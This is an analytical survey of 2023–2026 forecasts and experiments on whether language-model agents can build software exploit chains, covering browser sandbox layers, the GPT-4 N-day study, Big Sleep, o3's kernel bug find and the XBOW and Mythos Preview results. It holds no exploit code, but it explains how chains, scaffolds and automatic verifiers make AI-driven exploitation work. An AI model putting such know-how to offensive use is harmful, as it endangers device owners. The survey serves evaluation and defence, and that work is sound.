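# Forecasts by exploit developers and vulnerability researchers on AI-built exploit chains, 2023 to 2026

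## What a full exploit chain is and who makes these forecasts

A full exploit chain is an attack on a computer or phone that uses several software flaws in sequence, each to get past one barrier, until the attacker reaches the goal. Intelligence agencies and police forces buy these chains to read data on a target's device, and software makers pay researchers who build one and report it. From 2023 onwards, exploit developers, vulnerability researchers and AI company staff publicly forecast whether and when a language model would build full chains without human help.

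A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that lets someone do something its makers meant to forbid. It is a *zero-day* while the makers don't know about it and so have no fix. It becomes an *N-day* once they have disclosed or fixed it but some machines still run the old version. An *exploit* is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to gain a forbidden ability, such as running the attacker's own code.

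An *exploit primitive* is a limited ability that a flaw gives an attacker, such as writing a few bytes to memory, which a developer uses to build an exploit. Mark Dowd, who has spent much of his career selling exploits to Western governments, described how primitives vary in quality in *Zero Day Markets with Mark Dowd* (2024), an interview on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever. A good primitive lets the attacker choose what to write, where, and how much. Many flaws offer less, but the best exploit writers can make something reliable out of a poor primitive.

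A *mitigation* makes flaws harder to exploit without removing them. Address randomisation, for example, moves a program to a new place in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory does not know what lies where. A researcher at Zero Day Engineering who wrote exploits for several parts of Google's Chrome browser faced address randomisation, several other long-established mitigations and three specific to Chrome. Attackers need chains mainly because of *sandboxes*, which confine a program so that taking it over does not give control of the whole machine.

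### A browser chain, barrier by barrier

Suppose someone using Chrome opens an attacker's web page. In the conference talk *The V8 Heap Sandbox*, Groß (2024) drew the usual route from that page to control of the machine.

The chain begins in V8, the Chrome engine that translates a web page's JavaScript programs into machine code while the page runs. Google's V8 team reported in 2024 that every Chrome exploit caught in real attacks from 2021 to 2023 started with memory corruption in the renderer, the process that draws web pages. In 60% of cases the flaw was in V8. Most V8 flaws are subtle logic errors. In the team's simplified example, the engine stores the length of a list, runs some of the page's code that shortens the list, and then writes to a position that no longer exists, overwriting whatever is now in that memory. Rewriting V8 in a safer programming language would not solve the problem,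 because V8 contains a compiler, and a wrong assumption in the compiler ends up in machine code that the safer language doesn't check. An attacker can often use one such error to build a strong primitive, the ability to read and write memory at will.

The engine's own sandbox limits what that primitive can reach. V8 keeps the script's objects in a reserved region of memory. It stores references as distances from the start of the region, or as entries in a protected table, so that a corrupted reference cannot lead to the rest of the process. An attacker who controls everything inside the region may still be unable to run their own machine code, and needs another vulnerability to get out. The V8 team began paying for such escapes in April 2024, while warning that the sandbox was not yet a strong security boundary. It had also built a test mode that gives testers full read and write access inside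 the region and detects damage outside it. An automatic check like this, called a *verifier*, matters to the forecasts because it means a program can make thousands of attempts without a person judging each one.

An attacker who escapes the engine's sandbox can run code in the renderer, but the process sandbox still confines that code. Chromium's *Sandbox*, a design document from the open-source project behind Chrome, describes the Windows version. The renderer has almost no rights of its own. For most of what it needs from the system, it relies on a more privileged process, the broker, which checks requests against a fixed policy. The designers assume that the code inside the sandbox is malicious. Mozilla's *Sandbox Architecture* describes a similar division in Firefox. To escape the process sandbox, the attacker needs a flaw in the broker, in some other process outside the sandbox, or in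 the messages that pass between them.

The operating system's kernel, the core program that controls memory, files and devices, sits beneath these layers. The process sandbox relies on the kernel to enforce its limits, so a kernel flaw can undo them. The Chromium project acknowledges that it has no practical way to stop sandboxed code on Windows from calling system services, although it does block renderers from one large part of the kernel. Some attackers exploit the kernel directly from the renderer. Others first escape the sandbox through a more privileged process, which gives them an ordinary user's rights, and then use a kernel flaw for *privilege escalation*, the step from those rights to full control. The term "full chain" therefore does not always refer to the same end point. For example, in 2026 Google paid the security company XBOW for a Chrome chain that ended with code running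 outside the sandbox and contained no kernel flaw.

A single flaw is seldom enough because it gives an attacker only the privileges of the component that contains it. Dowd recalled that a phone chain once took two flaws, one to get in and one in the kernel. Sandboxes raised the number to three, and later defences pushed it towards five, while the access gained at the end shrank. If one critical part is missing, a seller of complete chains has nothing to deliver, although the other parts keep some value. Joining the parts takes what Dowd called "a great deal of engineering", because each exploit needs certain conditions before it runs and leaves the system in a particular state afterwards.

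### What a chain cost in human work

In *Zero to Calc in Six Days*, Dolan-Gavitt (2026) estimated that building a Chrome full chain before language models took four people six to nine months, or two to three person-years. He gave the figure in a single sentence, without a breakdown, in an article about how his company, XBOW, had done the job in six days, and a high baseline makes that result look more impressive.

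Interviews with people in the trade suggest the same order of magnitude. For *Crash (exploit) and burn*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, DeSombre Bernsen (2025) consulted about thirty people from exploit companies, intelligence agencies and government. She concluded that one zero-day exploit against a widely used product may take six to eighteen months of full-time work. Three interviewees support that range. She discloses that one of them is her husband, who runs a US military research programme to automate the building of exploit chains. Her figure is also for an exploit and not explicitly for a chain. She uses "exploit primitive" for each whole exploit within a chain, a larger unit than the one defined above. Both estimates are practitioners' recollections, and nobody seems to have kept a public log of hours to test them against.

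Google's reward programme gives a much shorter figure. Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* calls exploit development "a lengthy process" and expects a working exploit within about six weeks of the first report, with more time on request. Those six weeks don't include the time spent finding the flaw, and the researcher may need to exploit only that one.

DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees guessed that thousands of people worldwide can find zero-days and write exploits for them, and that the number who could learn to do it well is in the low hundreds. Companies told her that new graduates need at least another year of training before they produce anything a customer would buy.

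Dowd said government buyers want an exploit that is silent, fast and reliable and that works on many devices. A failed attempt can freeze the target's phone, and a target who notices may hand the phone to an investigator, after which the software's maker fixes the flaw and every customer loses the exploit. Published exploits often work only on the one or two phones the researcher has. Raising the success rate from about 70% to 95% or more, across a wide variety of devices, is often most of the work. The developer also has to maintain the exploit, because a new version of the browser may force them to rewrite crucial parts. Dowd thought it absurd to imagine an agency stockpiling fifty Chrome exploits, since a single new defence could break all the exploits that relied on the same technique.

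Buyers pay more for exploits with these qualities. The broker Zerodium advertised up to $2.5 million for an Android chain, though Dowd remarked that almost nothing on offer meets the conditions for the top sum. A former White House cyber official told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who does not know the market might sell a good bug for $100,000, and that middlemen could raise its price to between $750,000 and $1 million. Public reward programs pay for less polished exploits. SecurityWeek reported in August 2025 that Google had paid $250,000, its maximum for such a flaw, for an escape from Chrome's process sandbox that worked 70% to 80% of the time. By Dowd's account, the commercial work begins at roughly that success rate. A model that opens the calculator on a test machine has crossed the barriers, but its exploit still needs that work before an intelligence agency would buy it.

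### Four claims that forecasts blur

"AI can hack browsers" may stand for any of four claims, and they leave very different amounts of work to people.

| Claim | What the model does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds a flaw | Identifies a real vulnerability | Work out whether an attacker can use it, then build everything |
| AI exploits one flaw | Turns one vulnerability into a working exploit | Deal with the remaining barriers |
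| AI builds a chain under human direction | Finds flaws and builds the stages | Choose targets, redirect failing searches, decide which parts to join |
| AI builds a chain after one prompt | Everything from the search to the finished chain | Write the prompt and set up the tools |

There is a wide gap between finding a bug and exploiting it. DeSombre Bernsen explains that once researchers have a bug, they must still ask whether it does anything useful, whether it does so reliably, and how many versions it works on. In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Claude Mythos Preview, the company's strongest model that spring, could find complex flaws. They said they were more worried about its ability to turn those flaws into primitives and combine the primitives into complete attack chains.

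Human effort and the number of barriers can also vary independently. Anthropic described engineers with no security training who asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning. They gave very little help, but an exploit that runs code on a remote machine need not have crossed a script engine, two sandboxes and a kernel. XBOW's Chrome work, by contrast, involved several barriers and a good deal of human steering. Anthropic also mentioned a "20-gadget ROP chain" in an attack on a file server, but "chain" there means a series of code fragments strung together within one exploit, regardless of the number of barriers.

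Direction and autonomy are harder to separate than the table suggests. A *scaffold* is software that gives a model tools, instructions and a place to work. It turns the model into an *agent*, which runs tools, reads the results and continues towards a goal. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview turned vulnerabilities into exploits without human intervention, using scaffolds that some Anthropic researchers had written beforehand. A scaffold that works on any target can reasonably be treated as part of the machine, but one with knowledge of Chrome's defences built into it still contains some of the expert's work.

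### Who forecasts, and what they gain

Independent researchers often have no product that depends on whether AI can build exploit chains, but a striking forecast in either direction can add to their reputation, which brings speaking invitations and clients. Many also care about the craft. DeSombre Bernsen met researchers who regard exploitation as an art, which gives them some reason to doubt that a machine will master it.

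Exploit sellers depend on scarcity, because buyers who believed that a model could build a chain for the price of computing time would pay less for a human-made one. Security Conversations' *Mark Dowd on AI hacking, exploit chains, zero-day sales*, an April 2026 podcast episode, presents Dowd, by then director of the exploit company Vigilant Labs, as doubtful of the AI "hype machine". That doubt is in line with his commercial interest. But sellers know better than almost anyone what a dependable chain requires, and they must usually stay ahead of public research to have anything to sell. They can't publish most of their evidence because their work is secret.

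AI laboratory staff see the strongest models months before outsiders do. Even a sincere warning from them can serve as advertising, because if the public believes it, their employer gains a reputation for capability and support for its decisions about release. Cheng and colleagues give exploit development as a main reason Anthropic offered Mythos Preview through a restricted programme, Project Glasswing, instead of to everyone.

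The link between forecasts and sales is clearest for security vendors. Oege de Moor, XBOW's chief executive, said in a press release that attackers were now moving at startling speed and that defenders had to keep pace. XBOW sells defenders the means to do so. Taiwan's Central News Agency carried the release as *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (2026). In the same release, OpenAI, whose model XBOW had used, spoke of giving such capabilities to more defenders, who would also be OpenAI's customers.

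None of these interests makes a forecast wrong. But they are a reason to give extra weight to people who speak against their own interests, such as an exploit seller who expects models to take over his work or a laboratory employee who says the company's model fell short.

### What makes a forecast checkable

Readers can later judge a forecast right or wrong if it gives a date, a target, a time horizon and the level of human help. The date shows which models and results the forecaster could have known about. The target has to be specific, because a script engine running alone, a browser with its sandbox switched off and an up-to-date phone pose very different problems. The target should also include the end point, whether that is running code outside the sandbox or full control of the machine, and how often the attack must work.

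A forecast's horizon is the date by which the predicted event must have happened. Dowd's best-known prediction, which he dates to about 2018, was that over time fewer people would have access to full chains and prices would pass $10 million. It had no horizon, so rising prices can support it, but a year of lower prices could not refute it.

Forecasters also need to say what they count as human help. "Without a human" might mean one prompt and no further contact. It might also allow a person to supply the vulnerability, restart the agent when it stalls, or pick the best of twenty attempts. A forecaster who has not ruled these out can claim success even if the agent had such help.

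## Early forecasts in 2023 and 2024

In 2023 and 2024, language models could explain code and spot simple flaws in it, but they rarely produced a working exploit. Practitioners argued mainly about whether a model could exploit even a single flaw. Few gave dates for their predictions or discussed full exploit chains.

In December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt predicted that "a model in the next couple years" would write code for vulnerabilities in real software. Dolan-Gavitt, then an assistant professor at New York University, later wrote XBOW's account of its Chrome chain. His prediction appeared in CyberScoop's *ChatGPT shows promise of using AI to write malware*, after he had given ChatGPT an exercise for beginning students. It recognised a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets a program write past the end of a block of memory. Its exploit failed only because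 the input had the wrong number of characters, and it corrected the error when he asked it to look again. Matt Suiche, a director at Magnet Forensics, was sceptical and told the same reporter that modern exploits require new techniques, which AI could not yet invent.

Dolan-Gavitt's forecast ran to roughly the end of 2024 and could have referred to any target from a small web application to a browser. He was arguably right about web applications by April 2024, but no published result from 2023 or 2024 would make him right about browsers.

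In April 2023, Rob Joyce, then director of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, made a forecast for the next year. In DefenseScoop's *NSA: ChatGPT and similar tech will make hackers more effective*, he asked whether someone could give a model a piece of software and have it find all the zero-day exploits, and answered "No". Federal Times (2023) quoted him as ruling out "super-AI hacking" in the near term, while expecting hackers who used AI to outperform those who didn't. His forecast held for that year, though a model could have been dangerous even if it found far fewer than all the zero-days. He later told Lyons, a reporter for The Register, that at the 2024 RSA security conference he was still telling people not to worry about a "zero-day AI armageddon".

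The announcement for *Race Against the Machine*, a 2023 talk at BSidesAugusta, said that models like GPT-4 had already cut the time needed to exploit a known flaw from months or weeks to hours or minutes.

In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a two-year forecast, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. The NCSC expected AI to make exploit development more efficient but judged that the work would "continue to rely on human expertise" in the near term. It predicted only "minimal uplift" in malware and exploits for companies that sell hacking tools to states. It thought the most capable states might gain more, because they might hold enough malware to train a model on. The forecast assumed no breakthrough in "transformative AI", and the NCSC warned that one could change zero-day development. That assumption makes the forecast hard to refute, because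 a breakthrough was the most likely way for it to fail. In a 2025 update, the NCSC judged that attackers were almost certainly using AI to improve their existing methods of exploit development, which fits the earlier forecast.

### The GPT-4 experiment of April 2024

In the best-known experiment of the period, four computer scientists at the University of Illinois reported that an agent built on GPT-4 had exploited 87% of a set of N-days (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*). The agent was simple, at 91 lines of code plus a prompt. It could browse websites, search the web, use a terminal, edit files and run code. For each flaw, the researchers set up a vulnerable copy of the software in an isolated environment, gave the agent the flaw's public description, and judged by hand whether the attack had worked.

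The researchers tested 15 flaws, 14 of them from the public CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Nearly all were in web software. The exceptions included a flaw in a Python package and one that let a program escape from a container, a kind of sandbox used on servers. Five of the 15 involved cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run hostile script in a visitor's browser. None involved memory corruption, which is how Chrome exploit chains usually begin. The researchers mentioned a real iPhone attack as an example of sophisticated hacking, but they did not test anything like it.

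GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) at least once in five attempts. Its success rate on a single attempt was 40%. GPT-3.5 and eight models with openly available weights exploited none of the flaws. Two open-source scanners also scored zero, although the researchers acknowledged that the scanners could not handle several of the types of flaws tested.

When the researchers withheld the description, GPT-4's success rate fell to 7%, or one of 15 flaws. They concluded that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it. But GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases and exploited only one of those five, so without the description it usually failed at exploitation even after finding the flaw. The sample is small, but it suggests that the description, or what the agent could look up with its help, provided information on how to attack the flaw as well as where to find it.

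The researchers' cost estimate also indicates how easy the flaws were to exploit. An attempt cost $3.52 on average, or $8.80 per successful exploit. They compared this with $25 for a human expert, assuming the expert would need half an hour per flaw, whereas DeSombre Bernsen reported months of work for widely used products.

Daniel Kang, the group's senior member, told The Register by email in April 2024 that "GPT-5 and future models" would likely be much more capable than the tools then available to unskilled hackers. He named an unreleased model but gave no date, and the forecast was easy to meet because unskilled hackers mostly run other people's programs. He complained in Axios' *AI models inch closer to hacking on their own* (2024) that many readers took the paper as a strong statement about current agents, when its purpose was to show a trend.

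### Rohlf's rebuttal

Chris Rohlf, a security researcher who had once worked as a web application tester, had already criticised the group that February over an earlier paper, which reported that a GPT-4 agent had exploited 11 of 15 flaws on test websites. In *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, Rohlf (2024) objected that the group had not compared the agent with existing tools that automate the same attacks. On 50 real websites, which the group had picked because they looked old and poorly maintained, the agent found one flaw, and it did no concrete harm.

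On 21 April, Rohlf (2024) replied to the N-day paper in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, arguing that the agent had probably found ready-made exploits on the web. He found public exploits, most only a few lines long, for 11 of the flaws, and the official US vulnerability database linked to them. He thought GPT-4 had acted as "an intelligent scanner and crawler" that joined existing pieces together.

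This objection holds, although Rohlf could not prove that the agent had copied anything. The agent could search the web and, according to The Register, follow links in the descriptions. Fang and colleagues noted that 11 of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model is unlikely to have remembered those exploits, but an agent with web access doesn't need to remember them. As a control, Rohlf proposed supplying the description and turning off web search. He tried a version of this on the container flaw, and GPT-4 failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contain. His test was informal and covered only one flaw, but the published paper contains no such control.

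Rohlf was also right that the sample favoured simple cases. Fang and colleagues kept only flaws in open-source software that they could reproduce, which excluded many because old software is hard to rebuild. A success rate on 15 such flaws is weak evidence about the thousands of vulnerabilities catalogued each year, and weaker evidence about browsers.

Rohlf's complaint about secrecy is also reasonable. The group published no prompts, code or transcripts, so nobody could check what the agent had done. OpenAI had asked the group to withhold the prompts, which it offered to share on request. Rohlf answered that publication would have put nobody at risk, which is hard to dispute for the flaws that already had public exploits.

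Other parts of the rebuttal are weaker. Rohlf thought the phrase "autonomously exploiting" implied that the agent could also find flaws, but the paper's title limits the claim to known vulnerabilities and its abstract gives the 7% figure. He rejected the suggestion that GPT-4 had an "emergent capability". The evidence for one was thin, but the nine other models achieved nothing with the same tools and the same access to public exploits. In early 2024, only the strongest model in the test could read an advisory, navigate an application and adapt an attack until it worked. The owner of an unpatched server would also care little whether the agent had invented the exploit or downloaded it. Rohlf criticized the paper for making a claim without a measurement, but he gave no measurement for his own claim that models help defenders "orders of magnitude" more than attackers.

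Rohlf confined his conclusions to "current state of the art models" and made no forecast, while Kang said he cared about the trend. They disagreed about what GPT-4 had done in a laboratory that spring. Even if Rohlf was right about that, Kang could still be right about later models. In 2026, Anthropic reported results from a far harder test, in which Claude Mythos Preview independently built eight working exploits from a set of 18 Firefox security patches.

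The Illinois group soon conceded part of the point about discovery. In their June follow-up, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024), they replaced the single agent with a team because a lone agent struggled to plan ahead and explore different kinds of flaw. In the abstract, which Schneier reproduced in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, they acknowledge that earlier agents "still perform poorly" on flaws unknown to the agents. They call such flaws zero-days, using the term more loosely than usual.

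Doubts about autonomy persisted into autumn 2024. In an IBM interview by Gregory (2024), the academic Shanchieh Yang called language models a "co-pilot for hacking" that needed human instruction and feedback. He wondered whether the Illinois agent had really worked without human intervention.

### Why exploit developers expected to keep their work

Ben Hawkes, a former head of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, explained why models were still poor at finding bugs in the 2024 Isosceles blog post *Robots Dream of Root Shells*. Each interaction with a program multiplies its possible states, so the search soon becomes enormous. Models could also read only small pieces of a large program at a time, although Hawkes expected that limit to ease. He worried more about training data, because researchers publish hundreds of accounts of how to trigger a bug but seldom explain how they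 came to look in the right place.

Hawkes's argument about data also applies to exploitation. Attackers hide their best techniques, so public writing lags behind private practice, and a model trained on public text learns the older methods. He thought the few groups with enough private research had an opportunity to train a model on modern exploit development, but he did not predict when this would happen.

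He was writing about a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which teams built AI systems to find and fix flaws in real software. Its rules did not require exploits. A DARPA contest in 2016 had included them, but only for small programs in an artificial environment. In *DARPA AI Challenge!*, Dave Aitel (2023) had told entrants they were really building for future models, but he too was discussing how to find and patch bugs.

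In the conference keynote *Vulnerability Research in the Age of AI*, Alisa Esage (2024), founder of the research and training company Zero Day Engineering, argued that finding vulnerabilities depends mainly on recognising patterns, which suits language models. She said exploit development depends on reasoning while repeatedly testing ideas against a running program, as well as on abstract thinking and a fixed goal. She concluded that non-trivial exploit development would need "another leap in AI evolution".

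Esage gave no date and did not say what would count as a leap, so nobody can say exactly when her condition was met. She also sells training in the skill she expected to remain human. Still, she correctly identified reasoning as the difficulty in 2024. Engineers could already address part of her list, because a scaffold can give a model a goal, a debugger and as many attempts as the budget allows.

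### Naptime and Big Sleep

Project Zero had been building such a scaffold since mid-2023. Glazunov and Brand (2024), two of the team's researchers, described it in June under the name Naptime, chosen because it might let them nap while it worked. An agent could look up parts of a program's source code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. When the agent reported success, a separate component checked whether the program had crashed. The agent could also make many fresh attempts, which worked better than having it consider several ideas in one attempt.

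Glazunov and Brand tested Naptime on CyberSecEval 2, Meta's set of small artificial programs. Meta's researchers had concluded that models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. Glazunov and Brand thought the test had been unrealistically hard because models had to answer at once, without tools or visible reasoning. Their results for GPT-4 Turbo, on a scale from 0 to 1, show how much these conditions mattered.

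| Task | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Memory corruption, shortcut removed | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The shortcut was an easy, unintended way to crash many of the test programs. Google measured the memory-corruption scores for Meta's prompt with a crash detector it had added. Once the shortcut was removed, tools alone raised the memory-corruption score only slightly, and most of the gain came from repeated attempts with an automatic verifier. Adding one sentence that told Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, to find and exploit a vulnerability raised its buffer-overflow score from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

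Glazunov and Brand warned that a poor testing method could hide a breakthrough, so low scores in early 2024 were weak evidence of what models could do. But they did not take their own high scores as a sign that autonomous attacks were close. On the memory-corruption tasks, a crash counted as success, and a crash is far from a working exploit. Each test program was also certain to contain a bug that the agent could reach, whereas in a real system much of the work is deciding where to look and what an attacker can control. Project Zero wrote that "substantial progress is still needed" before such tools would affect researchers' daily work. They gave no timetable and did not discuss exploit chains.

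Within four months, the system had found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Project Zero had by then partnered with Google DeepMind and renamed the system Big Sleep. The team reported the flaw in early October, SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, and Google Project Zero (2024) announced the discovery on 1 November. Willison (2024) noted that the fix came before the flaw reached an official release, and that the system used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from the June tests.

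Big Sleep started from a known vulnerability and looked for variations on it rather than searching open-endedly, according to SANS NewsBites' *Google 'Big Sleep' LLM Tool Finds Zero-Day Vulnerability* (2024). This is a narrower search than the one Hawkes had described, because an earlier discovery already suggests what kind of mistake to look for. Big Sleep found the flaw but did not turn it into an exploit. In a passage quoted in Hasnain's *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, the team called the results "highly experimental". They thought a fuzzer (a program that feeds software huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks) would probably find at least as much if it were built for the particular target.

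## How forecasts moved in 2025 as models found Linux kernel bugs

Google's Big Sleep team had used a purpose-built scaffold to find a flaw in SQLite. In May 2025, a single researcher found a flaw in the Linux kernel by sending code to a model that anyone could pay to use. The result convinced some experienced researchers that models could help them find bugs, but many still expected people to write the exploits.

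### A kernel flaw found with o3

On 22 May 2025, the vulnerability researcher Sean Heelan published *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, which describes finding a zero-day with o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. He used no scaffold and gave o3 no tools, so it could read the code he sent and write a report but could not run anything.

The flaw was in ksmbd, the part of the kernel that shares files over a network. Heelan had been searching ksmbd by hand, as a break from building tools around language models. When OpenAI released o3, he tested it on the bugs he had already found.

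Heelan's test bug, CVE-2025-37778, was a *use-after-free*, meaning the program keeps using a block of memory after freeing it, when an attacker may have put something else there. It arose when a client logged in through Kerberos, a common authentication system. He thought the bug was not trivial, but he could have explained the code to a colleague in ten minutes.

He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, including the routine that handles the login command, the functions it calls down to three levels, and the code that receives requests and closes connections. He wanted a selection that an automatic tool could repeat for every command. But he chose three levels because the known bug required them, and he told o3 to look for use-after-free flaws. He also asked it to report nothing rather than risk a false alarm. He hadn't tested whether his instructions helped, and compared writing them to "saying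 a prayer".

In 100 runs, o3 found the bug 8 times. It reported no bug in 66 runs, and Heelan counted 28 false alarms. (These figures add up to 102, perhaps because a run could produce more than one report.) Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the bug in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Sonnet 3.5 never did. Heelan called o3's result a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7, though with so few hits the difference could be due to chance. Even an 8% success rate is useful, because nine independent runs would have a better than even chance of at least one hit. But someone then has to tell the hit from the false alarms, and Heelan had no verifier to do that.

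Heelan next gave o3 the routines for every command, about 12,000 lines, and ran it another 100 times. It found the known bug once. Among the other reports, he noticed a flaw that was new to him, later assigned the identifier CVE-2025-37899. When two connections share a session and a client logs off on one, the kernel frees the user's record even though a request on the other may still be using it. Finding this flaw requires reasoning about two tasks that run at the same time. Heelan knew of no earlier public case of a language model finding a flaw of that kind.

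He also learned from the report that his own proposed fix for the first bug was inadequate because a second connection could still reach the freed memory. When he reread o3's earlier reports, he found that some contained the same mistake and others did not.

Heelan had found a vulnerability with o3's help but did not present an exploit. According to o3's output, the flaw could let an attacker run code in the kernel, but Heelan's post does not demonstrate this. An exploit developer would still have had to get the timing right, control what replaced the freed memory and get past the kernel's mitigations. Even a working exploit would have been weak evidence about browser exploit chains, because an attacker could reach this kernel flaw directly over the network.

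Heelan also did much of the search himself by choosing the target, naming the type of flaw and reading the reports. He estimated the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 to 50. He told expert researchers and exploit developers that "the machines aren't about to replace you" and that o3 could make them much more productive. He thought o3 had a reasonable chance of solving a problem, or helping to solve it, if the problem fitted into fewer than 10,000 lines of code.

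This was mainly a judgement about the present. He expected the ratio of true reports to false ones to improve, but he gave no date and made no prediction about full chains. He later tested exploit writing directly and published that experiment in January 2026.

### Forescout's test of exploit writing

Between February and April 2025, the security company Forescout tested whether a moderately skilled attacker could use existing models to find and exploit flaws. It advertised a study of more than 50 models but ran only 44: 16 with openly available weights, 17 commercial ones and 11 that sellers promoted as unrestricted, often on criminal forums. It could not test another 12 "underground" models because the sellers had abandoned them or wanted payment. Most of the underground models that worked well were commercial models accessed through a different interface.

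Each model was tested on two finding tasks and up to two exploitation tasks. The table's last column counts the fully correct results that Forescout listed for individual models.

| Task | Failure rate | Fully correct, out of 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Find a buffer overflow in a simple file server | 48% | 23 |
| Find where a program uses an invalid memory reference | 55% | 11 |
| Exploit a simple buffer overflow | 66% | 15 |
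| Exploit a flaw in how a program prints text | 93% | 3 |

Two of the failure rates need explaining. The 55% figure treats most partly correct answers as passes. The 93% figure includes models that never attempted the last task, because Forescout's rules stopped a model that had failed the first exploitation task five times. Of the 15 models that passed the first exploitation task, 3 passed the second. (Forescout also described a success by Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the first, but left that model out of its listed results.)

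Only DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental and OpenAI's o3-mini-high solved the last task. All three had given partly correct answers to the second finding task. Under strict marking, more models exploited the simple overflow than found the invalid reference. These results don't fit the idea that models master finding bugs before they learn to exploit them.

The comparison is uneven, though, because the researchers helped the models with the exploits. For the finding tasks, they sent one prompt and scored the answer. For the exploitation tasks, they talked with the model, ran its commands, returned the results and steered it away from mistakes. Gemini failed in its first run after more than two hours of dialogue. It succeeded on its third attempt, after switching to a different technique, and the researchers made some small corrections without telling it. They also widened a search range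 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 when the one it suggested was too narrow. The exploitation tasks therefore tested whether a model could exploit one flaw under human direction.

Forescout's results supported its conclusion that the world was "still far from LLMs that can autonomously generate fully functional exploits". Its test programs were also much easier than modern targets: the samples for bug finding had about 350 lines, the exploitation tasks came from a hacking game, and none involved a chain through several sandboxes.

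But the results were poor evidence of how long "far" would remain accurate. The models worked through chat windows, with a person operating the debugger. Some underground bots kept no memory of earlier messages, and the chat service they used limited messages to 4,096 characters. The test could not show what the same models would do as agents that could run a debugger themselves.

Forescout's researchers reported "remarkable progress" during their three months of testing and expected agents to leave users less work, especially in debugging. They wrote that AI's limited effect on attackers "may be about to change", but they gave no date and did not discuss full exploit chains. In a 2026 retest, Forescout found that half the models it tested could write working exploits autonomously.

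### Forecasts from June to October

In June, Aitel and Geer (2025) argued in *AI and Secure Code Generation* for keeping people involved. They wrote that models could quickly find flaws in open-source libraries, but that deciding whether an attacker could exploit those flaws required "distinctly human expertise". Dave Aitel had founded the security company Immunity before he joined OpenAI in 2024, and Dan Geer was a senior fellow at In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies.

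They said a person had to decide, for example, whether an attacker's data could reach the faulty code, which platforms and configurations were involved, and whether existing defences made the flaw harmless. They wrote that this analysis was "firmly beyond current AI capabilities". They also doubted that models could yet match an average human at reading code for bugs.

They described the skill of turning bugs into attacks as rare "at least for now", and expected models to learn to debug, write threat models and map how data moves through a program. They did not say when this would happen, and they were discussing software security in general. Aitel's job gave him a reason to stress progress, so the limits he described carry somewhat more weight.

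Brendan Dolan-Gavitt also made an undated forecast, in NYU Tandon's *AI agents are getting better at writing code*. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had run models on 188 open-source projects and found 17 new bugs, 15 of them zero-days, but only about 2% of the flaws overall. Dolan-Gavitt expected AI to lead to more zero-day attacks by easing a shortage of people who could both find new flaws and build exploits for them. He said such attacks were rare because of this shortage. His forecast did not mention exploit chains.

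In October, the cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier quoted the security writer Daniel Miessler's prediction that attackers would have the advantage for three to five years, and longer against weak defenders, and added, "I agree" (Schneier, 2025, *Daniel Miessler on the AI Attack/Defense Balance*). Miessler reasoned that attackers could already work from public information, whereas models could not yet absorb everything a defender knows about its own company. The three to five years would end between 2028 and 2030, but the forecast is about who benefits more from AI. It does not predict when a model will build an exploit chain, because attackers could keep their advantage throughout with stolen passwords and known flaws.

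Eight days later, Schneier on Security published *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay by Schneier, Google security executive Heather Adkins and security entrepreneur Gadi Evron. They thought AI agents already rivalled elite hackers and sometimes surpassed them "in sophistication". They warned of a possible "singularity event for cyber attackers" and suggested that attackers might one day look for new vulnerabilities during an operation instead of months beforehand.

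They cited events from that summer as evidence. XBOW had reached the top of the US ranking on HackerOne, a platform that pays for bug reports, after submitting more than 1,000 reports. Seven teams in DARPA's contest had found 54 vulnerabilities in four hours of computing time. Criminals had used Anthropic's Claude to break into networks, steal passwords and write extortion demands. These examples support a forecast that AI will make hacking faster and more common. They give much weaker support to the claim about elite skill, because none of them shows a model getting past the defenses of a modern browser or phone.

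The authors wrote about AI automating parts of "the attack chain", by which they meant the stages of a break-in, such as staying hidden and controlling infected machines. An attacker can complete these stages with a stolen password and no new exploit. The authors expected AI eventually to exceed people in speed, scale, scope and sophistication, but didn't say when. They also thought that the most skilled people would "likely retain an edge for now", which seems to conflict with their statement that agents sometimes surpass the elite. They described their account of how defence might develop as speculation.

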